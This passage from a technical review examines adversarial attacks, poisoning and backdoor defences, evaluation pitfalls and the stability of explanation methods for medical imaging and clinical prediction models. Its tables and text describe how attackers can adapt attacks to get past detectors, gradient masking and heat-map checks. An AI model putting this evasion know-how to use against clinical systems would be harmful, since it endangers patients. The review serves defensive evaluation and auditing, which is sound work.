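The table gives results for PGD on CT images of organs. FedAvg averages all the hospitals' updates, and FedBN lets each hospital keep its own normalisation layers. Each cell gives accuracy, then the attack's success rate, both in percent.

| Training scheme and budget | No defence | Counter-attack | CLIPure |
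|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, ε = 0.01 | 77 / 14 | 21 / 14 | 74 / 14 |
| FedAvg, ε = 0.05 | 49 / 42 | 16 / 35 | 53 / 35 |
| FedBN, ε = 0.01 | 3 / 92 | 3 / 93 | 2 / 93 |
| FedBN, ε = 0.05 | 0 / 97 | 1 / 98 | 0 / 97 |

Attack success changed little in these figures, although Fime and colleagues write that both defences consistently reduce it. With FedBN, repeated-step attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. With FedAvg and the smaller budget, the counter-attack defence left the success rate at 14% and cut accuracy from 77% to 21%, so it did far more harm than the attack.

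On images of kidney tissue, FedAvg with the same defence had an accuracy of exactly 32.07% under every attack at every strength. The model was probably giving every image the same label, which no attack could change. Its apparent improvement under PGD, from about 4% to 32%, is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

### Detectors and ensembles

A detector tries to reject altered images without changing the model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add faint random noise to an image and compare the model's predictions before and after. The noise should hardly change the prediction for a clean image, but it should disrupt a tuned perturbation and move the prediction back towards the original class. They usually flag an image when its prediction changes by more than twice the standard deviation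 of the changes seen in clean images.

Across three networks and three kinds of images, the detector caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images, with a best result of 99.8%, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The test made the task easier in three ways. The repeated-step attacks stopped as soon as the prediction flipped, which left the image close to the point where noise could flip the prediction back. The researchers also discarded failed attacks and images that the model had misread before any attack. When they included both for one chest X-ray model, detection fell from about 99% to 86%. They also chose the noise level that worked best on the test images.

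They also claim that nobody can craft an attack adapted to the detector, but they report no attempt to craft one. An attacker could keep altering the image after the prediction flips, until noisy copies of it get the same wrong prediction. The predictions before and after adding noise would then agree, and the detector would miss the attack.

Real attacks are presumably rare, so even a 3.0% false alarm rate would make most alarms false. Suppose a hospital reads 100,000 images a year and someone has altered ten of them. At the 86% detection rate, the software would catch eight or nine of those but also flag 3,000 clean images. Only about one alarm in 350 would be real, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

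An ensemble combines the answers of several models, in the hope that an attack on one will not fool the others. Suppose an altered image has a 30% chance of fooling each of three models. A majority vote is wrong 22% of the time if the models fail independently, but 30% of the time, no better than one model, if the same images fool all three. The transfer attacks of Finlayson and colleagues suggest that similar networks are closer to the second case. An attacker with copies of all three models can also attack their average directly.

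### Defences against poisoning

None of these defences removes a backdoor that the model learned in training, so poisoned data need separate measures.

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who supplied or changed it, and when. If an investigation shows that one technician mislabelled 300 X-rays, the developer can use the record to find them, remove them and retrain the model. Abtahi and colleagues recommend provenance as the main defence for historical transplant records and for purchased models. Provenance doesn't prevent an attack by someone with a legitimate role, because a false label from an authorised employee has the same kind of record as a correct one.

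Filtering looks for suspicious examples before training. One method, spectral signatures, examines the network's internal values for all images with the same label and removes those that stand out in a shared direction, as images with a hidden mark often do. A filter that catches 95% of 250 poisoned images and wrongly removes 1% of a million clean ones would leave about 12 poisoned images and discard 10,000 clean ones. Images of rare diseases also stand out, so the developer should check which patients' images the filter removed.

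In federated learning, nobody can inspect another hospital's data, so the central server has to judge the updates each hospital sends. Suppose five hospitals propose changing one of the model's weights by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 11. The extreme value pulls the mean up to 3.0, but the median is 1.0. Using the median is a simple form of robust aggregation. It fails if the attacker submits 1.1, and Abtahi and colleagues report that attackers can keep malicious updates within the normal range. The median can also exclude the update from an honest hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's.

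Disagreement between models can reveal poisoning after deployment. Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from different suppliers alongside earlier versions of the hospital's own model and having clinicians investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. They say the scheme has not been validated, and that it is still unknown how much computing it would need or how many false alarms it would raise.

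The scheme detects broad failures better than rare triggers. Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of images, or about 20 disagreements among 500 patients from one demographic group. If poisoning makes one model fail on another 5% of these patients, the number rises to about 45, which is easy to notice. But if an attacker puts a hidden mark on ten of the 50,000 images the hospital handles each year, those ten cases would be hard to notice among about 2,000 ordinary disagreements. Comparing versions also fails if the earlier versions were trained on the same poisoned data, and comparing suppliers fails if their models were built from the same poisoned model.

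### How evaluations of defences go wrong

The simplest mistake in testing a defence is to use a weak attack, because an attack that hardly affects an undefended model cannot show that the defence works. In the study by Pal and colleagues, PGD lowered one undefended network's AUC for collapsed lung tissue only from 0.756 to 0.745, a smaller drop than the one-step attack caused.

An attack's settings can show that it is weak. At their highest attack strength, Fime and colleagues combined a budget of 0.05 with ten PGD steps of 0.003. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.03 in total, so the attack could not use its full budget. A tester should keep doubling the number of steps and try several random starting points until accuracy stops falling.

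Some defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness. In the earlier linear model, changing 50,176 pixels by 2/255 each raised the predicted risk from 12% to 87%. If the developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels, then for most pixels a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero. PGD therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust in the test.

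But if brightness values are evenly spread, about 12% of the pixels are close enough to a rounding boundary that a change of 2/255 moves them to the next level. Each of those pixels then changes by 1/15, more than eight times the attacker's change, so the total effect is about the same as before and the risk still rises to about 87%. An attacker can find this change by computing the gradient without the rounding step.

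If a defence hides its gradients, a one-step attack may beat PGD, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, although the stronger attack should never do worse. Another check is to let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can beat a constant guess. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack is broken.

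The most common gap is an attack that takes no account of the defence. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* warns that many published defences fail under adaptive evaluation, in which the tester designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence, and under attacks that use no gradients. Each kind of defence needs its own adaptation:

| Defence | How to adapt the attack |
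|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Use many steps and random starts, and budgets and types of change not used in training |
| Blurring, compression or other cleaning | Include the cleaning step in the gradient, or approximate it where the true gradient is zero |
| Random noise | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Detector | Penalise changes that raise the detector's score as well as changes that fail to fool the model |
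| Ensemble | Attack the combined output of all the models |

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models for everyday images, uses a fixed set of automated attacks called AutoAttack. Using the same attacks makes results comparable and is a sensible minimum. It cannot replace adapting attacks to a new detector, because AutoAttack was not designed for that detector.

Finally, the result at one budget is a poor predictor of the result at another, as with the model observer at 0.01 and 0.1. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may also still be vulnerable to a visible patch or a redrawn image.

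### A checklist for papers and vendors' claims

Suppose a vendor claims that its software "blocks 99% of adversarial attacks". A buyer can ask for the following.

1. **The threat model.** The claim should state it, including the perturbation budget and its brightness scale. Without this, 99% has no meaning.
2. **Clean performance of the whole defended system.** All the usual measures, including calibration, should come from a test with the defence switched on. The results should include the number of ordinary images that the defence rejects.
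3. **The same attack on the undefended model.** If that model survives too, the attack is too weak to test anything.
4. **The attack settings.** The number of steps multiplied by the step size should comfortably exceed the budget. Results with more steps and more starting points should be nearly the same.
5. **An adapted attack.** Someone who knew exactly how the defence works should have tried to defeat it, preferably someone who did not build it. At least one attack should have used no gradients.
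6. **A curve instead of a point.** Accuracy should appear for several budgets, including one so large that every defence must fail.
7. **The number of attacks that get through.** If an attack flips 95 predictions in 100 and the detector catches 90 of those images, 5 get through. If it flips 40 and the detector catches 30, 10 get through. The count should start from all the test images, not only those on which the attack worked.
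8. **A clinician's reading of the altered images.** Otherwise some "successful attacks" may have changed the disease itself.
9. **The details of any certificate.** The buyer should compare the certified radius with the length of the changes in the threat model, and check that the hospital will run the smoothed model that the certificate describes.
10. **Separate evidence on poisoning.** The vendor should be able to trace its training data and any purchased model it started from. A stronger test has one team plant marked images in a copy of the training data and another team look for them without knowing the mark.
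11. **The version tested.** Retraining or a new cleaning step can undo a defence, so the vendor should repeat the attacks after every such update.

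## Whether an explanation stays the same when it should

A model's predictions can pass every robustness test while its explanations keep changing. Suppose a model gives an intensive care patient a 53% risk of death, compared with an average of 10%, and SHAP divides the difference among five features. A doctor opens the record twice in one morning, and the software recalculates the SHAP scores each time.

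| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Age | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Creatinine | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Heart rate | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Platelets | 0.075 | 0.085 |

A screen that lists the three highest scores would first show lactate, age and creatinine, and then lactate, heart rate and platelets. This change is a fault because the patient, the model and the prediction are the same. But an explanation should change if the model starts to use different evidence. A tester changes one thing at a time to tell these cases apart.

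| Test | What stays fixed | What a different explanation can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the method | Model and patient | Random error in the explanation method |
| Retrain the model | Patient, training data and the method's random choices | The new model reaches its prediction in another way |
| Encode a variable differently | Patient and, if possible, the trained model | The model receives different information, or the method divides the scores differently |
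| Perturb the input slightly | Model | The method is unstable, or the model uses other evidence for the new input |

Rerunning comes first because random variation between runs can affect all the later tests. If two runs on the same patient and model differ by 0.02, a difference of 0.02 after retraining does not show that retraining had any effect.

### Measuring the difference

The ℓ2 distance between two sets of scores φ and φ′ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

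D = √Σᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ′)²

In the example, four scores change by 0.01 each, so D = √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02. That is small compared with the total of 0.43, but two of the three features on the doctor's screen have changed.

The top-k Jaccard distance measures this change. It is 1 minus the fraction of listed features that appear in both top-k lists. The two top-three lists contain five different features and share only lactate, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With three features per list, the only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A tiny change that swaps the third and fourth features gives 0.5, while reordering the top three features gives 0.

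Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the whole order and gives the top places more weight. Let Aₖ be the share of the first k features that two lists have in common, and d the number of features. The version in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is

RBO = (1 − p) Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹Aₖ + pᵈ, with p = 1 − 1/d

For the two runs, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, which gives an RBO of 0.81 and a distance (1 − RBO) of 0.19. Completely reversing a list of five features gives a distance of only 0.47, so 0.19 is a larger difference than it looks.

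For heat maps, testers often use structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images window by window:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness in a window, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The software averages the scores of all windows, and identical maps score 1. Large blank areas can inflate this average. Suppose a bright spot covers 5 of 100 windows and moves to the other lung. The 5 windows it left and the 5 it now covers score about 0, but the 90 windows that are blank in both maps score 1, so the average is 0.9. Averaging only the windows that at least one map highlights avoids this problem.

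The best measure depends on what the clinician will see. If the screen lists three features, the tester should use the top-three Jaccard distance. If it shows bars with numbers, the tester should also report how much each number changes.

### Rerunning the method

SHAP replaces unknown features with values from a set of patients called the background. Software usually draws a limited number of these patients at random, so two runs can give different scores.

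Hwang and colleagues measured this variation with two random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices. One seed controlled the model's training and the other the choice of 100 background cases. The researchers changed one seed while keeping the other fixed and ran each setting five times, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person. They tested five kinds of model on four main datasets. The only medical one, Diabetes, contains measurements from 392 women of Pima heritage.

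To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For the ℓ2 distance, they twice split a total score of 0.4 among the features at random, with the same features tending to get the larger shares both times. For rankings, they made two randomly disturbed copies of the same order. They varied the amount of randomness and used the smallest average difference as the threshold.

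At most a negligible share of pairs exceeded the ℓ2 threshold, but this is weak evidence of stability because the threshold is high. For five features, the paper's formula gives about 0.084, four times the distance in the intensive care example. The ranking threshold is too low. For German Credit it was about 0.3, and the smallest possible change in a top-three list is 0.5, so every change counted as large. The results in the table are therefore the share of pairs whose lists differed. They are for a transformer adapted to tabular data, which had the highest top-three rates of the five models on the four main datasets.

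| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with a different top feature | People whose top feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | | |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Arrhythmia (extra test) | 420 | 278 | 78–84% | 36.0% | 54.8% |

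The Diabetes results come from 79 test patients, so 11.4% is nine women. Most changes in that dataset affected the second- or third-ranked feature. In the arrhythmia data, which have far more features, even the top feature differed in more than a third of pairs.

Explanations could be unstable even when the model's confidence in a prediction was high. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose predicted probability of bad credit was 94%, yet no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This case is extreme, as the median applicant in that dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

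A larger background made the top-three lists more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different lists fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training patients reduced it to almost zero. Eight features have only 256 subsets, so the software can evaluate all of them instead of sampling at random. Clinical models with few inputs can often avoid rerun variation in this way.

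Another remedy replaces the random background with a small set of typical cases calculated by K-means clustering. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also slightly changed what the explanations measured. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found with the full background in 78–90% of comparisons. For the decision tree, the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for a random background.

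In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explanation method 50 times per patient and measure how much two features' score distributions overlap, rather than comparing pairs of runs. The distance they use is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. Suppose creatinine's score averages 0.09 and heart rate's 0.08, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The distance is then 0.55, and if the scores vary independently, a single run ranks heart rate above creatinine about 24% of the time. A tester sets a minimum distance and counts how many places at the top of the list meet it.

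In Conti and colleagues' tests with a random forest, SHAP had at least as many reliable places as LIME for all 50 patients in the diabetes data and for 74% of patients in the heart disease data. On the diabetes data, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. Hwang and colleagues probably found more variation because they drew new background patients for each run, whereas Conti and colleagues appear to have kept the same ones. A vendor could pass a rerun test by fixing the random seed, which makes the display repeatable but leaves the choice of background patients arbitrary. The tester should therefore change both the seed and the background patients.

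### Retraining the model

Developers retrain models when new data arrive, and training involves chance, for example in a network's starting weights. If creatinine and urea rise together in nearly all patients, one trained copy of a model may rely mainly on creatinine and another on urea, and both may predict the same risk for the same patient. SHAP would correctly give creatinine the high score for the first copy and urea the high score for the second. A doctor who sees a high score for creatinine should therefore treat it as a description of the installed copy, and as weak evidence that the creatinine result itself matters more than the urea result.

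To isolate the effect of retraining, the tester keeps the explanation method's background data and random seed fixed, retrains the model several times on the same data, and compares explanations only where the predictions agree. If one copy of the model gives a patient a risk of 20% and another gives 60%, different explanations are expected, and the main problem is that the predictions disagree. A separate test with new training data shows how an update might change the explanations.

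In Hwang and colleagues' study, retraining generally changed explanations more than rerunning did on the two small datasets, Diabetes and German Credit, while rerunning changed them more on the two large ones. Retraining on a small dataset can produce more varied models, and many clinical datasets are small, so a rerun test alone will often miss the larger source of variation. For language models, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) notes that scores for individual words are also sensitive to randomness in training.

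The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) found that 62 of 75 studies did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations. Three studies trained the same kind of model on different data and concluded that the explanations were stable. But in one, the correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.59, so each set accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. The explanations were also for whole populations, and such explanations can look stable even if the maps for individual patients vary.

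Choosing the model with the most stable explanations can also mean accepting worse performance. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* describes work by Tian and colleagues in which models that predict cognition performed worse when their feature weights were more reliable.

### Encoding a variable differently

The same fact can enter a model in several forms. A hospital might record age in years or in bands, and chest pain as one column with four categories or as four yes-or-no columns. If an explanation method gives the single column a score of 0.12, it might give the four columns 0.03 each, and chest pain would rank below a feature that scores 0.05. The tester should therefore have the method treat all columns from one variable as a single feature, as Hwang and colleagues did.

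In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether grouping ages into bands changes the explanations of a model that predicts high income from census data. He trained a random forest once, then gave it the midpoint of each person's age band instead of their age, using 3, 5 or 10 bands. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people with SHAP and LIME, and compared each change in the explanations with the variation between reruns on unchanged data.

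With age split into three equally wide bands, SHAP's score for age changed by a median of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. That was 59 times the variation between reruns, the highest ratio among the six versions of the bands; the lowest was 2.4. LIME's change exceeded its own rerun variation in only two versions. Without the comparison with reruns, a tester might have attributed LIME's random variation to the age bands.

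Patel's ratio of 59 would probably be lower if each run had used new background people. His reruns appear to have used the same 40, so they left out the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured.

Validating the predictions would not have revealed the change. The AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages, and at most 5.8% of people got a different predicted class. The ranking of features also hardly changed, with a median overlap of 100% between top-three lists. In Hwang and colleagues' reruns, by contrast, the scores changed little but the lists changed a lot. A tester who reports only scores or only rankings can therefore miss a change in the other.

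The changed scores may have been correct. Splitting ages into three equally wide bands replaces every age below about 41 with 29. Patel proves that SHAP explains the model with banded ages exactly as it would explain the original model if the ages of the patient and the background people were replaced in this way. A 40-year-old's score should therefore change if the model receives an age of 29. The fault is in displaying the patient's real age beside a score calculated for a different age.

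The neuroimaging review reports that skull stripping, an image preparation step that removes everything but the brain from a scan, often alters the explanations. Researchers should therefore name the exact preparation steps when they report stability results.

### Perturbing the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a widely cited measure for this test in 2018, the local Lipschitz ratio. It is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, among all inputs x′ within a distance ε of the patient's input x:

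L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε

The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input depends on the input's units. One mg/dL of creatinine equals 88.4 µmol/L, so the same change in creatinine gives a ratio about 88 times as large in mg/dL as in µmol/L. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation avoids this. Random variation between runs can also inflate the ratio. If two runs on the same unchanged patient give explanations that differ by 0.02, a perturbation of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 20 even if it has no effect on the explanation. The tester should use the same random seed for both inputs and set a minimum size for the perturbation.

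An explanation with a high ratio can also be correct. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the predicted risk when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Raising a patient's lactate from 3.9 to 4.1 raises both the lactate score and the prediction by 0.3. The ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and it grows without limit as the two values get closer to 4, even though the explanation describes the model accurately. Conti and colleagues cite this objection from Agarwal and colleagues, who argue that using the ratio means assuming a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. One of their alternatives divides by the change in the model's output instead. In the lactate example, a simple version of that ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1 however close the two values are.

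For images, testers usually compare the saliency map of a clean image with that of a corrupted copy. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with networks that detect malaria parasites in pictures of single blood cells. They added random noise, black and white specks, or blur to 100 images that the networks had classified correctly, and measured the rank correlation between each image's two maps.

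The correlation for Grad-CAM maps stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption grew. Kanamugire and Djoumessi conclude that maps can become unreliable at noise levels plausible in a clinic while accuracy remains comparatively stable, so a clinician could see a correct prediction beside a misleading map. But they also report that the maps' stability closely followed the networks' confidence.

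Both statements can be true if the maps deteriorate somewhat earlier than the accuracy. EfficientNet had the least stable maps, but its Grad-CAM map still marked the original region when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. The network classified 98% of images correctly at 0.10, but only 59% at 0.35. For this network, the dangerous combination of a correct prediction and a changed map therefore seems limited to moderate noise.

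Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest that low confidence could trigger a human review, since confidence usually fell before accuracy did. Their results do not support relying on this under heavy noise. At the highest noise level, a vision transformer was right on 57% of the images but had an average confidence of 83%. They define confidence as the probability of the correct answer, but with two classes and 57% accuracy, the average under that definition cannot exceed 78.5%. The 83% is probably the average probability of whichever answer the network chose, so it would have given clinicians little warning.

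A map may change on a noisy image because the method failed or because the network used other parts of the image. A deletion test can help distinguish the two. The tester removes the patches that the clean map marks as important from the noisy image and records the fall in the network's score, then does the same with the patches that the noisy map marks. If the second removal causes the larger fall, the new map probably reflects a real change in what the network uses. Kanamugire and Djoumessi ran insertion and deletion tests, in which all the methods beat a random choice of patches, but they do not report this comparison on corrupted images.

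In *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the predictions and the explanation maps changed together when the researchers moved the same network design from one group of patients to another, or combined scans with clinical data. The change in the maps may well be correct, and maps that stayed the same would have been more suspicious. It is still weak evidence of faithfulness, because a poor method's maps would also change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto and colleagues, 2026) compares ten explanation methods and includes both natural and deliberate corruption.

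### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues studied what they call the disagreement problem, in which different methods give different explanations for the same model and patient. Patel notes that Krishna's group found practitioners resolve these conflicts with improvised rules.

Disagreement between explanation methods has a different cause and remedy from instability within one method. For the function min(x₁, x₂) described earlier, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule divide the score differently, but both are stable because each gives the same result whenever it is calculated exactly. Rerunning them therefore will not resolve the disagreement. Averaging over runs can reduce instability, but averaging two methods gives a score that answers neither of the questions they were designed to answer. A tester should decide which question matters to the clinician, then name the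 method and its settings in the specification.

Agreement between explanation methods is reassuring only if they could plausibly have disagreed. In the Alzheimer's study, SHAP and Integrated Gradients ranked clinical features almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 in the two groups of patients. A cognitive test score was the most important feature in both groups, and most reasonable methods will find a feature that dominates so clearly. Methods may also agree because they are closely related. The version of SHAP in the malaria study is Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

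Kanamugire and Djoumessi mark where two explanation maps differ by more than the average difference plus one standard deviation. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which both highlight broad regions, disagreed in large connected areas, which in EfficientNet lay near the parasite's edge. Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagreed in scattered specks. A connected area of disagreement is more likely than specks to mislead a clinician, because it can look like a finding.

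### Stability, clinical relevance and randomisation checks

Some evidence suggests that stable explanations are also clinically relevant. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) tested seven measures of explanation quality on eight attribution methods, using brain scans from two large studies. It compared the measures with known differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions and radiologists' judgements. The only measure that performed consistently well was the stability of explanations across models trained from different random starting points. Many widely used measures had almost no correlation with the clinical evidence.

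One plausible reason is that retrained models differ in their accidental features but rely on the same anatomy to predict the outcome. They can also rely on the same shortcut. If every retrained model uses the chest drain to detect a pneumothorax, the maps will be stable and faithful but useless for untreated patients. The radiologists' judgements also measure only whether the maps look plausible. The result supports using retraining stability to choose among explanation methods for brain scans, but it does not validate the map for an individual patient.

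A stable explanation must also reflect something the model learned. A method that always highlighted the same patch of the lower right lung would get a perfect stability score. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two randomisation checks in 2018 that test for this problem. The first, described earlier, replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. The second trains a new model on shuffled labels, so that healthy patients' images may be labelled "pneumonia" and the reverse. This new model can memorise its training images but cannot learn what pneumonia looks like. If the properly trained model's maps closely resemble the new model's, they show little of what the properly trained model learned about the disease.

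*Interpretable machine learning for dementia* describes Adebayo and colleagues' work as a check that explanations are robust to small perturbations. The randomisation checks work the other way round, because a good explanation has to change. A tester needs both kinds of result, ideally with the same similarity measure and the same images, as in these invented examples:

| Explanation | Similarity after retraining | Similarity after randomising the weights |
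|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Map that mostly traces edges | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Map that depends on what the model learned | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A tester who looked only at the first column would choose the fixed patch. The third map is the least stable, but it is the only one that depends strongly on the trained weights. If its similarity of 0.70 is too low for clinical use, the tester should find out whether this comes from rerun variation or from real differences between the trained models.

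## Whether an explanation can be manipulated

Noise, reruns and retraining change explanations by accident, but people can also change an explanation on purpose, or keep it the same when it should change.

| Manipulation | Who could do it | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the input so that the explanation changes and the prediction does not | Anyone who can edit an image before the software reads it | A biopsy in the wrong place, or a heat map that looks sound to an auditor |
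| Alter the input so that the prediction changes and the explanation does not | The same people | A false diagnosis that passes a check of the heat map |
| Build the model so that its explanations leave out what it uses | The developer, or the supplier of a network the developer starts from | Approval for a model that relies on a shortcut or a forbidden feature |

Researchers have demonstrated all three in experiments, but the studies described here report no real case in a hospital. An attacker who can edit an image could usually change the prediction too. But a false heat map beside a correct diagnosis is less likely to raise suspicion than a false diagnosis, which may contradict the patient's symptoms or an earlier report.

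### Same prediction, different explanation

A gradient explanation can change a lot while the output hardly moves, because the output is the height of a function and the gradient is its slope. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(200x₁)

In the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(200x₁), the last term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01. The derivative is 1 + 2 cos(200x₁) with respect to x₁ and always 1 with respect to x₂. At x₁ = 0, the derivatives are 3 and 1, so x₁ looks three times as important as x₂. Moving x₁ to 0.0157 changes the output by only 0.0157, but the derivative with respect to x₁ falls to −1.

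If x₁ is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, this is a change of four grey levels in 256. A saliency map that uses absolute values would then show the two pixels as equally important, while a map that keeps only positive scores would leave x₁ out.

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. A ripple with height A and frequency ω adds up to Aω to the slope and up to Aω² to the curvature, here 2 and 400. A ripple ten times lower and ten times finer would change the output by at most 0.001, but the slope would still swing between 3 and −1, over a tenth of the distance. A limit on how much the output can change, however strict, therefore doesn't limit how much the gradient can change. Both sets of scores are correct derivatives, so the attacker exploits a real property of the model, not an error in the explanation software.

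Integrated Gradients resists this ripple because its scores must add up to the change in output. But it is vulnerable where a small change can switch which input determines the output. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), it attributes the whole output to the smaller input, which is x₁ at (1, 1.01) and x₂ at (1.01, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 therefore reverses the explanation, although the output is 1 at both points. The Shapley rule splits the output equally between the inputs in both cases.

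According to Repetto and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to show that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues then showed that an attacker can choose what the altered explanation looks like. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends these targeted attacks to CLIP, an image–text model, and reports that CLIP's predictions stay the same.

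### Ten explanation methods under attack

Repetto and colleagues ran the broadest medical test, published in *Machine Learning*. They trained eight networks on three public datasets: photographs of skin lesions, cross-sectional scans of the retina and chest X-rays of children. Four are convolutional (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four are transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT). They used eight explanation methods for the convolutional networks and two others for the transformers, and attacked 100 randomly chosen images per method.

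The attack starts by listing the k pixels with the highest scores in the original map. It then searches for an altered image x′ that lowers their average score:

minimise (1/k) Σᵢ I(x′)ᵢ + λL(x′, ŷ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

I(x′)ᵢ is the new score of listed pixel i, and L is a loss that grows as the model's output moves away from its original prediction ŷ. The search resembles projected gradient descent, with a budget ε of 2/255 and up to 100 steps. It keeps the best image for which the model still gives the original label. The probability of that label may change, because λ is only 0.0001. A fall from 95% to 55% would count as an unchanged prediction, although a doctor who sees the percentage would notice it.

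Besides SSIM and the ℓ2 distance, Repetto and colleagues used a new measure called convolution density agreement, ρ. The software replaces each pixel's score with the average over a 3 × 3 block and divides by the total, so that the scores of each map sum to 1. Then

ρ = 1 − JSD(Dₐ, D_b)

where Dₐ and D_b are the two processed maps. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The averaging is meant to treat two maps as similar when they mark neighbouring pixels.

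The table averages the published results over four networks and three datasets for each method.

| Method | Average SSIM | Lowest and highest SSIM | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional networks* | | | |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.62–0.93 | 0.70 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.55 | 0.38–0.86 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.28–0.76 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.33–0.65 | 0.51 |
| FinerCAM | 0.45 | 0.26–0.79 | 0.50 |
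| Grad-CAM++ | 0.43 | 0.23–0.54 | 0.61 |
| Input × gradient | 0.43 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.62 |
| Plain saliency | 0.32 | 0.27–0.45 | 0.63 |
| *Transformers* | | | |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0.53–1.00 | 0.82 |
| LibraGrad | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.62 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a baseline image. Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM refine Grad-CAM. AttnLRP passes the prediction back through a transformer layer by layer, and LibraGrad corrects a transformer's gradients before the software computes a map.

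Plain saliency has the lowest average SSIM of all ten methods, but Repetto and colleagues list it among the four strongest for convolutional networks because of its ρ. That assessment is generous, since Integrated Gradients has the same average ρ and a higher SSIM.

Values of ρ around 0.6 are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If two unrelated maps each mark a random half of the pixels, their agreement is 0.5 before the averaging step and about 0.96 after it, because averaging over 3 × 3 blocks evens out both maps. Real maps are less uniform, so their chance level is probably lower, but a tester should measure it by comparing the maps of different patients.

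SSIM has a similar problem on the retinal scans. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.34 on skin images and 0.72 on retinal scans, while plain saliency rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. Large parts of a retinal scan are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scores those parts zero in both maps. SSIM counts blank windows as a perfect match, so the higher average probably does not mean that the explanations resisted the attack.

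The preprint also reports inconsistent values of ρ for the transformer PiT with LibraGrad on skin images, 0.75 in one table and 0.50 in another. Using the lower value would reduce LibraGrad's average from 0.62 to 0.60.

### SmoothGrad and the missing rerun

Repetto and colleagues also applied lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to all the test images. These are the SSIM results for ResNet50 on skin images, with the network's accuracy:

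| Perturbation | Accuracy | Plain saliency | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the explanation | 91% | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

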